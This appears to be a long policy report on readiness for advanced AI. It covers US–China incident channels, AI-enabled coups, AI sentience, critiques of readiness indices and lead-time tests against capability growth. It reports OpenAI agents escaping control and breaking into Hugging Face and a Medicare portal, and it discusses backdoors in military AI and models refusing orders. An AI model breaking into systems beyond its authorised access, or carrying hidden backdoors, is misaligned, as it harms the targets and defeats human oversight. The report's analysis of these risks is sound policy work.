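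David Frelinger and Mueller compare the transition to shooting rapids, where the crew only partly controls the boat and much of the task is getting through alive. They told RAND (2026) in a podcast that they took the word "rideout" from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, each superpower feared a surprise attack that would destroy its weapons. By the late 1960s, both had forces that could survive one, so their leaders had less reason to act hastily.

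In the earlier example, a state attacks if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance of being disarmed. If backup data centres and stronger defences reduced that chance from 30 to 10 per cent, the state would do better to wait, even if its rival stayed ahead in AI.

The nuclear standoff became calmer because both sides could survive an attack, but protecting American data centres would not reassure China about its own. Chinese officials might also see American countermeasures as preparation for war. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND proposal, addresses this problem more directly by combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Rideout also would not change the pace of AI development, so it would do little to stop a developer from losing control of its own system.

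### The US–China dialogue after November 2026

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Head Topics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026).

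If runaway American AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might assume that the American government had sent them. A prompt call over a warning channel between the two governments could prevent that dangerous mistake, but only if the American government already knew about the escape. It might not, since OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

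Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Rediff also quotes a broader Chinese account, in which Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control.

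Bessent's wording is loose. An officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets would count as involved in the decision, and a minor autonomous action could still escalate. Compliance would also be hard to check, because the same software might recommend a target one day and fire on it the next. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that civilian and military AI are often identical in function, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies adopt standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military systems recognisable.

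Formal limits on AI development look unlikely for now. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. His government had tightened restrictions on AI chip exports to China shortly before, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. The two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel, which were expected within days, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

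### Rulers who no longer need soldiers or officials

Even dictators depend on soldiers to put down protests and on officials to collect taxes and carry out orders. If enough of them refuse, the ruler falls. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to obey, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all ten obey is about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). If one AI system directed all ten units and always followed the ruler's orders, that chance would be close to 100 per cent. Aligning the AI more closely with the ruler's wishes would increase this risk.

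MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people outside government could seize power. Someone at a company that builds military AI could add a backdoor, a hidden instruction that lets them take over the system later. If AI and robots made industry grow fast enough, a leading company might even build its own army. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this kind of danger to come before AI could seize power by itself, because taking power is easier with help from people who already have money and authority.

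Companies depend on their employees too. AI researchers can leave, warn the public or talk to outside evaluators, and a company that loses enough of them can't build its next model. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers form a union and refuse to work for developers or governments that cross agreed limits. They would have to act soon, because they will lose this influence once AI can do their jobs.

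No state has yet replaced its army with machines, and robots take time to build, so legislators would probably get some warning before one did. Governments could replace officials sooner, since office work is closer to what current models can do, and the change could attract less attention. A government that automated its tax office to save money would also remove people who might have objected to an order to investigate the opposition.

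One remedy is to let AI refuse some orders, as soldiers can. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to decide in advance what a model should do if, for instance, a president gives it an order that may violate the constitution. The model could refuse to help anyone seize extreme power, even by legal means. Outsiders would have to verify that the model behaves this way and has no backdoor.

Such a model could also refuse a lawful order by mistake, and its commanders might struggle to tell whether a refusal was principled or a sign of misalignment. A cautious version would refuse and alert a court or parliament, but take no action against its commander. Legislators could also require people who don't owe their jobs to the ruler to approve any use of automated forces at home. The Trump–Xi understanding would not restore this check, because a president who personally orders the attack meets its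 requirement for human involvement.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and giving many parties access to the best AI, which would make it harder for a single company or government to dominate the rest. Wider access also helps criminals, so they would still withhold dangerous knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons. All these rules are easier to pass while nobody knows who would benefit from breaking them.

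### Preparing for AI that might be sentient

If an AI system could suffer, the people who built it might have moral obligations to it. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Many philosophers think any sentient being has moral status, meaning its interests matter for its own sake.

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) measures how prepared 31 countries and other jurisdictions are for the possibility of sentient AI. Policy and professional readiness each count for 20 per cent of the score, while institutional engagement, research, public discourse and the capacity to adapt each count for 15 per cent. The United Kingdom scored highest, with 49 out of 100, and no jurisdiction was rated above "Partially Prepared". Research was the strongest category everywhere, and professional readiness was the weakest.

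Britain owes its position partly to a 2022 animal welfare law, which set up a committee to examine how government policy affects sentient animals. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher whom Rost cites, proposes similar committees for other cases where sentience is a realistic possibility but no one can prove it.

Language models helped produce the scores, which experts reviewed over several rounds. Rost calls the result preliminary and wants more experts to validate it. The total is a weighted average, so a high score for research can hide a low score for professional readiness. A country that raised its professional readiness by 20 points would gain only 4 points overall, even if its judges and doctors had started with no idea how to handle a claim that an AI was suffering.

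The case for calling such preparation premature starts with an assessment, cited by Rost, in which neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers compared current AI systems with six theories of consciousness and found no strong candidate. Some theories tie consciousness to a living body that regulates itself, which software lacks. Officials also have limited time, and AI already threatens hospitals, whose patients can certainly suffer. Official attention might reinforce mistaken beliefs, since one in five American adults already thinks some AI is sentient. Companies could also cite a model's welfare as a reason not to shut it down.

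But experts are far from certain. Rost reports a survey in which 67 specialists gave a median estimate of a 20 per cent chance that someone will create a digital mind by 2030. Two philosophers argue that, on one leading theory, some AI agents may already be conscious. Waiting for proof is also risky, because by the time there is any, companies may have built their businesses around systems that the law treats purely as property.

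Asking AI systems whether they have feelings will not settle the question. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to want AI companions that seem to have feelings and AI workers that deny having any, so a model's answers may reflect its developer's commercial interests.

The objection that preparation is premature applies much more strongly to granting AI systems legal rights than to research or an advisory committee. If every copy of an AI had a vote, whichever system copied itself fastest would gain the most political power. Rights to own property and make contracts could give AI systems a peaceful way to pursue their goals, but could also make it easier for them to displace people. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want researchers to work out which rights would be desirable, and under what conditions, before governments grant any.

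## Indices that score readiness

Many organisations publish rankings like the Sentience Readiness Index, most of which score how ready countries or companies are for AI in general. Governments and development banks use these scores when setting budgets and writing AI strategies, so it matters what the scores measure and whether a low score means a country is unprepared.

### How an index is made

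An index turns many facts into one number. Its makers choose a concept, such as readiness for cyberattacks, and pick measurable indicators to stand for it. They put the indicators on a common scale, decide how much each one counts, and combine them into a total. Each of these choices can change the ranking.

A common scaling method gives the best country a 1, the worst a 0, and the others a score based on where they fall between the two. Suppose an indicator measures how many days hospitals take to repair a known software flaw. If the fastest country takes 10 days and the slowest 110, a country that takes 30 days scores 0.8 (80/100). If the slowest country improves to 60 days, a country that still takes 30 days scores only 0.6 (30/50). The fastest country scores 1 in both cases, even if attackers can exploit the flaw within a day.

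The method of combining scores matters just as much. Suppose an index scores two countries on four equally weighted components of readiness. Country A scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and country B scores 0.7 on all four.

| Rule | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by four | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the fourth root | 0.52 | 0.70 |
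| Minimum: take the lowest score | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Different weights would break the tie in the first row. If A's weak component counted for 40 per cent and the others for 20 per cent each, A's mean would fall to 0.58. If the weak component counted for 10 per cent and the others for 30 per cent each, A's mean would rise to 0.82. B would stay at 0.7 under any weights.

When every component is necessary, as in the earlier example of a developer with no protection against theft, the minimum is the best guide. The geometric mean is a compromise that penalises uneven scores, but it can still mislead. A country that scored 0.52 on every component would have the same geometric mean as A. But if a health service needed at least 0.4 on every component to keep working through a cyberattack, only the country with even scores would meet that requirement.

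The minimum has a drawback too. If A raised its three strong components to 1, its score would not change, so its government would get no credit for the improvements. An index that uses the minimum should therefore also publish the components. None of the three rules can be used to determine whether 0.7 is enough.

### What four indices measure

The IMF publishes an AI Preparedness Index of national economies. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) wrote the latest edition of the Government AI Readiness Index for the consultancy Oxford Insights. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from a team led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, scores countries on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies.

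| Index | Coverage | Contents | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2023 data | 174 economies | Simple average of digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and legal frameworks | Singapore 0.80, Denmark 0.78, United States 0.77, out of 1 |
| Oxford Insights, 2025 edition | 195 countries | 69 indicators in 14 dimensions and six pillars | United States first, China eighth |
| Global Index for AI Safety, February 2025 | 40 countries | 12 dimensions in six pillars | United States 76.0, United Kingdom 74.6, China 72.7, Peru last with 15.8, out of 100 |
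| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | Nine companies | 37 indicators in six domains | Anthropic C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F |

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index mostly measures readiness to adopt AI. The IMF chose the four dimensions because they are likely to matter for smooth adoption, and the World Bank also describes the index as a measure of readiness to adopt and integrate the technology. China scored 0.63 and ranked 31st, according to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*. That score may be a fair estimate of how easily the Chinese economy as a whole could absorb AI, but the index provides little evidence about whether any of the 174 governments could contain an escaped model.

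Earlier editions of the Oxford index measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition measures more broadly how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". Its six pillars are policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The index covers some readiness for risk, because the resilience pillar includes monitoring and preparing for new risks to national security. But a government can rank well through its scores on the other five pillars.

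A country's scores can vary widely from pillar to pillar. Egypt earned a perfect 100 for policy capacity, as did the United Kingdom, Serbia and Australia, but only 57.5 overall, which placed it 51st, according to Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025*. If the six pillars count equally, Egypt averaged 49 on the other five.

China rose from 23rd place in the 2024 edition to eighth in 2025. The question and the indicators changed between editions, so the rise is a poor measure of how much China improved. Iida and colleagues suspect that China's true position is higher still, because outsiders can see little of what its government does with AI. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*, reported that the first version of the 2025 edition put China sixth with 75.55 points. Oxford Insights replaced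 that version a month later.

The Global Index for AI Safety comes closer to measuring readiness for risk. Its pillars cover a country's exposure to cyberattacks and AI incidents, its safety institutions, its laws and technical frameworks, its research, its part in international agreements, and its planning for existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Government planning makes up 60 per cent of the last pillar, and none of the 40 governments had any. The other 40 per cent comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2024 grades for the strategies of each country's AI companies, the highest of which was a D+.

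The United States nevertheless scored 76 out of 100. If the six pillars count equally, a country with no preparation for existential risk could score as high as 83.

The index also gives countries credit for having an institution, whatever that institution does. Argentina came 13th, ahead of Switzerland and Israel, although it had taken part in none of the ten international agreements and meetings the index counts. Its rank is probably due in part to its Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, which the index lists as a national AI safety institution. The Argentine government set up that unit to use AI against crime rather than to make AI safe.

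### How the company grades work

Seven specialists in AI research and governance graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute, each in the domains they knew best. They judged companies against fixed standards rather than against one another, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

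The overall grade hides large differences between domains. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing but a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in that domain. If each company's overall grade were its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F.

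The reviewers worked mostly from public documents, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. They had to assume that official reports were truthful, and they could not assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. A company that protects its weights well but publishes little could therefore get a worse grade than it deserves. Two of the 37 indicators also reward companies for cooperating with the institute, one for answering its survey and one for endorsing its 2025 statement on superintelligence.

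The institute kept 35 of the 37 indicators from the previous edition, so changes in its scores over time are more meaningful than changes in the Oxford index. OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta rose from D to D+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have created a durable alternative.

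The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face. The reviewers had given OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment, and no company scored higher. The grade was a less useful guide to what went wrong than the reviewers' advice to OpenAI, which was to evaluate the risks of using models internally before doing so widely, instead of afterwards.

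### Why the rankings disagree

The Inter-American Development Bank's *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026) finds that seven leading indices of AI readiness and governance have average correlations of only 0.33 to 0.47. A correlation measures how closely countries' scores on two indices move together, and it is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

The two figures come from different sets of indices, as Levy Yeyati (2025) explains in *Are we ready for AI?*, an earlier working paper with much the same findings. The average correlation was 0.47 among five well-known indices, including those of the IMF and Oxford Insights. At that level, one index accounts for only about 22 per cent of the variation in another (0.47²). The average fell to 0.33 when Levy Yeyati added two newer indices on AI governance and responsible AI.

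Individual pairs ranged from close agreement to mild opposition.

| Pair of indices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 |
| Tortoise Media (AI industry) and Stanford (research and AI models) | 0.88 |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 |
| Tortoise Media and OECD (digital economy) | 0.05 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI (human rights) and Stanford | −0.44 |

A country's rank can depend heavily on which index its government quotes. Across the seven indices, the gap between best and worst rank was 4 places for the United States, 12 for the United Kingdom, 31 for China and 61 for India.

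The bank's note gives five explanations:

- Definitional confusion. One index counts research papers, while another looks at whether civil servants could put AI into public services.
- Data blind spots. Index makers tend to use what is easy to count. They can miss Uruguay's digital public services, which are documented mostly in Spanish, or useful AI tools built outside formal research programmes.
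- Time lags. A ranking published in 2024 may rest on data from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.
- Insensitivity to context. If Norway and Nigeria face the same test, a Nigerian clinic's AI tool that works without the internet may earn nothing, while the country loses points for poor broadband.
- Misalignment with systemic transformation. Indices reward visible steps such as publishing a strategy, which may do little to change how a country's economy and institutions work.

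Some of the disagreement is harmless because the indices measure different things. The OECD's index concerns digital technology in general, and the Global Index on Responsible AI concerns human rights, so there is no reason to expect either to match a ranking of AI industries. Differences in which countries each index covers could also lower the correlations. Differences in scale, which Levy Yeyati also mentions, can't lower them, because converting scores from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of 0 to 100 leaves a correlation unchanged.

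Disagreement between indices is more troubling when they measure the same thing. Six of the seven include a measure of innovation and research, and those measures have an average correlation of only 0.58. A country's rating for AI research could therefore be quite different depending on the index.

Close agreement between indices doesn't prove that they are accurate. Levy Yeyati classes the Oxford index as measuring the capacity to adopt AI and the IMF's as measuring the capacity to adapt to its effects. A country could in principle be good at one and bad at the other, yet the two indices rank countries in almost the same order. Both may partly reflect something more general, such as wealth. Income per person and whether a country is in Latin America and the Caribbean together account for 39 per cent of the variation in the Oxford scores and 43 per cent in the IMF's.

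### Investing for the score

Once a ranking affects a government's reputation or funding, officials have a reason to raise the score as cheaply as possible. Levy Yeyati calls this "investing for the index". Suppose a ministry can spend £1 million on an AI strategy that raises its country's score by five points, or £50 million on offline backups for hospitals that no index counts. An official judged by the ranking has good reason to fund the strategy, even though the backups would protect patients far better in a cyberattack.

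Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy for data and AI aimed to rank the country among the top 15 in AI. The United Arab Emirates created prominent AI ministries and recruited researchers from abroad, which Levy Yeyati thinks it did partly to climb the rankings. He also reports anecdotal evidence that several Latin American governments published AI strategies, often in English, with hardly any budget to carry them out.

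These cases do not show how common the problem is. A government that aims for a higher rank may still do useful things, and foreign researchers are valuable whatever the motive for hiring them. But writing a strategy is clearly easier than building the ability to carry it out. According to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 135 countries, finds that more governments have AI strategies and laws but that many still lack the institutions and enforcement powers to protect people's rights.

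Levy Yeyati proposes an adaptive index to reduce the temptation. All countries would report on the same foundations, such as infrastructure and skills, and then choose further tracks that suit their aims, such as innovation or social resilience. Uruguay, for example, would not lose points for filing few patents if patents were not its priority. But a government could also choose the tracks on which it expects to score best. None of the proposed tracks covers loss of control or AI-assisted attacks, so a country could score well on all of them without a plan for either.

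### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

Another approach starts with a particular danger and identifies what would make a society suffer more or less from it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) does this for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks that use advanced AI. It builds on research into natural disasters and on Bernardi and colleagues' work on adaptation, and sorts indicators into three categories.

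Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more likely to suffer harm, such as heavy reliance on online services. Coping capacity covers the means to absorb a shock, respond and recover straight away, such as emergency teams and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce the risk over the following years, such as training more security specialists.

Vulnerability and coping capacity can overlap. A shortage of hospital beds, for example, makes a population more vulnerable and also limits the emergency response. The researchers considered defining vulnerability as the harm if society did not respond at all, which would separate the two cleanly, but they judged that too hard to measure.

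They tried the framework on Australia, using public data. The table gives some of what they found.

| Category | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more staff had suffered cyberattacks; the OECD average was 19.5% | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people; the OECD average was 4.6 |
| Coping capacity | A national cyber centre that responds day and night | Two of six Queensland hospitals in a survey had trained for such attacks in the past year |
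| Adaptive capacity | 15% of government bodies met required security practices in 2024 | No requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA |

Gandhi and colleagues could identify likely weaknesses from this, such as medical stockpiles and government security practices. They could not determine whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had neither defined an ideal level of resilience nor collected the same data for other countries. They did not attempt an overall score. They also left out loss of control, because researchers have not yet defined it well enough to measure how well a society could handle it.

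Data from other countries would only partly solve the problem. If hospitals took two weeks to restore their records in Australia and three weeks everywhere else, Australia would rank first, but its patients would still be in danger.

The trial also shows that a rank can be misleading. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, puts Australia in the top tier of its Global Cybersecurity Index, as a model for other countries. That index mainly records commitments such as laws, agencies and training programmes, so Australia can be in the top tier even though 85 per cent of its government bodies fail to meet the required practices. The Global Index for AI Safety takes its measure of cybersecurity from the same source, so it has the same weakness.

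Events in 2026 tested some of these indicators. The government's systems did not detect the break-in at the Medicare portal, which fits the 15 per cent figure better than the top-tier ranking. The national cyber centre was open day and night, but OpenAI's warning took five days to reach it. An indicator that records only whether a centre exists can't detect that kind of failure, which a drill could reveal.

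### A qualitative verdict on Europe

Researchers can also judge readiness without scoring it. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, assesses Europe's preparation for AGI along three dimensions. The researchers reviewed about 300 sources between July and November 2025, and they consider it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

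The researchers find that European and national institutions have limited strategic awareness, which is the ability to follow developments at the frontier of AI. The European Commission's lack of access to Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 later supported that judgment.

The second dimension is Europe's competitive position and the leverage it gives. Europe hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its companies' models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. Its start-ups attract a small share of global AI funding, few leading researchers work there, and electricity costs much more than in the United States. Europe's record on adopting AI is mixed, and it is probably somewhat behind the United States.

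The third dimension is how robust current policies are. The researchers find that EU strategies have become more ambitious but do not match the pace and scale of global competition and are too fragmented to deal with AGI.

Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe is "not adequately prepared for AGI". They call for an official report on AGI preparedness instead of proposing detailed measures. They want the President of the European Commission to order it, ideally within six months, from someone with both technical credibility and high political standing. Their model is Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness.

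This method can account for things that are hard to count, such as whether one part of the EU's strategy undermines another. It also lets the researchers treat a serious gap as decisive instead of averaging it away. But two teams could read the same 300 sources and reach different verdicts, because the method has no rule for drawing a conclusion from the evidence. The core review also included only sources in English, which is a significant limitation when studying a continent with dozens of languages.

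The figures also lack a threshold for readiness. Nobody knows whether Europe would be prepared with 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power or would need 30. More computing power would improve its bargaining position and might help it test models, but it would not restore a hospital's records after an attack. The conclusion is most convincing on awareness, because a government that can't follow what frontier models do will struggle to prepare for them in any other way.

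### Which methods could show that a country is not ready

It is easier to show that a country is not ready than to show that it is. The absence of one necessary component proves that a country is unprepared, but good scores on every known indicator don't prove that it is ready, because the list may be incomplete. Showing that a country is unprepared therefore requires identifying a specific danger, a component that the response can't do without, and the minimum level of that component.

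The total scores in the IMF and Oxford indices don't show whether a country is prepared for transformative AI, because they average many components and have no threshold below which a country counts as unprepared. A low ranking is still useful to a minister who wants to know why local firms are slow to take up AI.

One component of the Global Index for AI Safety is better evidence about readiness than the total score. The index found that none of the 40 governments had a plan for existential risk. If such a plan is necessary, all 40 were unready for that danger in early 2025, including the United States, which scored 76. The finding could be out of date, or a government might have a secret plan, but critics can check both possibilities.

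Of the four indices, the company grades come closest to having a pass mark, because the reviewers applied fixed standards and an F means failure. A company that has published no safety framework has not shown outsiders that it is ready. A better grade is weaker evidence than an F, since it depends largely on documents the company wrote itself.

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework could clearly show that a country is unprepared if governments set the missing baselines. The Australian trial already includes one baseline, the security practices that the government requires its own bodies to follow. In 2024, 85 per cent of those bodies fell short, so by its own standard the Australian government was not ready for cyberattacks, regardless of how it ranked against other countries.

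Other baselines could start from the harm a country is willing to accept. Suppose a health ministry decides that emergency wards must never lose their patient records for more than four hours. It tests 40 hospitals without warning, and 28 take longer to restore them. The ministry then knows that its hospitals are not ready and which 28 to help first. Another ministry could dispute the four-hour limit, but it would be arguing about how much risk patients should bear, which no choice of index weights can settle.

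## Whether preparation keeps pace with AI

A ministry that tests its hospitals knows which ones are unprepared today. To know whether they will be ready in time, it also has to compare how long the repairs will take with how soon the attacks will come.

### The lead-time test

A protection's lead time is the time from the decision to build it until it works. The protection is on track if its remaining lead time, L, is shorter than the time, T, until AI models gain the capability it guards against. The margin is T − L, and a negative margin means a period without protection.

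Protections often start working later than their official start date. New York's oversight office, for example, is still hiring, so when the RAISE Act takes effect in January, companies may send in reports before the office has enough staff to assess them.

When T ends depends on the danger. A developer needs a working sandbox before training the model it must contain. A hospital worried about criminals usually has until the capability becomes widely available to prepare. Encryption has to change much earlier, because a spy can copy a file now and decrypt it years later. If a file must stay secret for ten years, its owner needs stronger encryption ten years before anyone can break the old kind.

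Encryption also shows how suddenly T can shrink. A 2022 presidential memorandum set 2035 as the US government's goal for moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that in late 2026, after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, US agencies and eight companies, including Apple, Google and OpenAI, called for a rapid move. Organisations that had planned around 2035 may have less time than they thought.

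The lead time, L, is uncertain too. When the EU postponed its duties for AI in hiring and lending, it added 16 months to their lead time. The result of the test should therefore be a range. Suppose a government wants all DNA companies to screen their orders, which will take 12 to 24 months, and its advisers expect that in 9 to 30 months AI will be able to help novices make a dangerous virus. Screening could then come anywhere from 15 months late (9 − 24) to 18 months early (30 − 12). If every date within each range is equally likely and the two are independent, the chance that screening comes in time is 57 per cent.

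A plan should also work whether superintelligence arrives early or late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility and rejects any plan that needs longer. He also rejects plans that assume the decisive events will happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they don't.

### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress is METR's task horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the longest horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

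These figures depend on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In May it added a warning to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in its November update helped with this problem. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

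Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons do not represent equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 models and found that, for AI, 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

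Epoch AI estimates that its Capabilities Index has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two figures cover different periods, so the higher one does not prove that progress has sped up. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a point on such a scale, unlike a degree Celsius, need not represent the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI did find an acceleration on three measures, but they mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

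OpenAI's records of its own research are closer to ordinary work. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents did better on these longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could manage at a constant success rate more than doubled in seven months. Part of that rise may come from staff giving the agents different kinds of work.

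By the same figures, the agents seem to succeed half the time on tasks of roughly three hours, less than a tenth of the working week that recent models reach on METR's new scale. Naam is therefore right that benchmark results greatly overstate what the models can do in practice. But growth can still be fast from a low starting point, and a doubling within seven months leaves little time to build a protection that takes years.

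AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though this figure is also very uncertain. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

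Even specialists struggle to forecast AI capabilities a year ahead. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR and knows the data as well as almost anyone, revisits a forecast she made in January. She had predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she thought that forecast was much too low.

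### Eighteen months in Illinois

Illinois enacted its law on independent audits of frontier developers in July 2026, and the audits begin about 18 months later, in 2028. The table shows how much task horizons would grow in that time.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend since 2019, rounded | 6-fold |
| 4 months | Close to METR's estimate since 2023 | 23-fold |
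| 89 days | METR's estimate since 2024 | About 70-fold |

If the best models could complete 10-hour tasks when the governor signed the law, by the first audits they would be able to complete 60-hour tasks (a week and a half of work) at the slowest rate and 230-hour tasks (almost six weeks) at the middle rate.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the past trend may not continue. *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing power and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. AI that helps build its successors could instead speed growth up. Auditors also don't examine the horizon itself, so a 23-fold increase would not make it 23 times harder to check whether a company can shut down a training run, though it might make the result matter more.

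The lead-time test has to be applied to a specific capability, and the Illinois law is already late for one. On 1 September 2026, weeks after the law was signed, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra could break into well-protected systems unaided. The first Illinois audits were still about 16 months away. The law could still be in time for more dangerous capabilities.

### Ranking the evidence of readiness

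An official who claims that L is short needs evidence, and some kinds are much stronger than others. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | Somebody has considered the problem | There may be no money or staff behind it | Latin American AI strategies with hardly any budget |
| Funded body | People are working on it | They may lack skills or authority | New York's oversight office |
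| Exercise | Staff can follow the plan | Participants know it isn't real | RAND's crisis games |
| Outside test | The protection holds against someone looking for faults | The tester may see only part of the system | AISI's attacks on a simulated network |
| Real incident | The protection worked or failed under real conditions | The next incident may be harder | The Medicare break-in |

The order reflects how easily the evidence could have revealed poor preparation. A ministry can write a plan even if its hospitals are unprepared, but it can't restore patient records after an attack unless the backups work.

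An outside test is weaker if the tester can't publish what it saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose when a finding depended heavily on redacted material, but readers still have to trust its judgement.

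A successful response to an incident can also make defenses look stronger than they are. Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents, but those agents were not trying to do damage. And evidence goes out of date, since a hospital that fought off an attack in 2025 has shown only that it could resist the models of 2025.

### Signposts

The margin in the lead-time test is the date a capability arrives minus the date the protection starts working. L and T both shrink by a month every month, so the margin changes only when one of those dates changes. Useful signposts are therefore measurements that would make an official revise a date.

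| Signpost | Source | Latest reading | The gap may be widening if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' success on research tasks of 4–8 hours | OpenAI | 35% in October 2026, up from 13% in March | It rises faster than expected |
| Rate of improvement at Anthropic | METR | About twice the earlier rate | The rate rises further |
| Lag of open-weight models behind closed ones | Epoch AI | About 4 months | The lag shrinks |
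| Research effort on safety and alignment | OpenAI | Up 77% from January to September 2026 | Other research grows faster |
| Time from a break-in to a warning to the government | Company and government records | 84 days in the Medicare case | The delay grows |
| Government bodies that meet required security practices | Australian government | 15% in 2024 | The share falls |
| Starting dates of safety laws | Official texts | EU high-risk duties postponed by 16 months | More dates slip |

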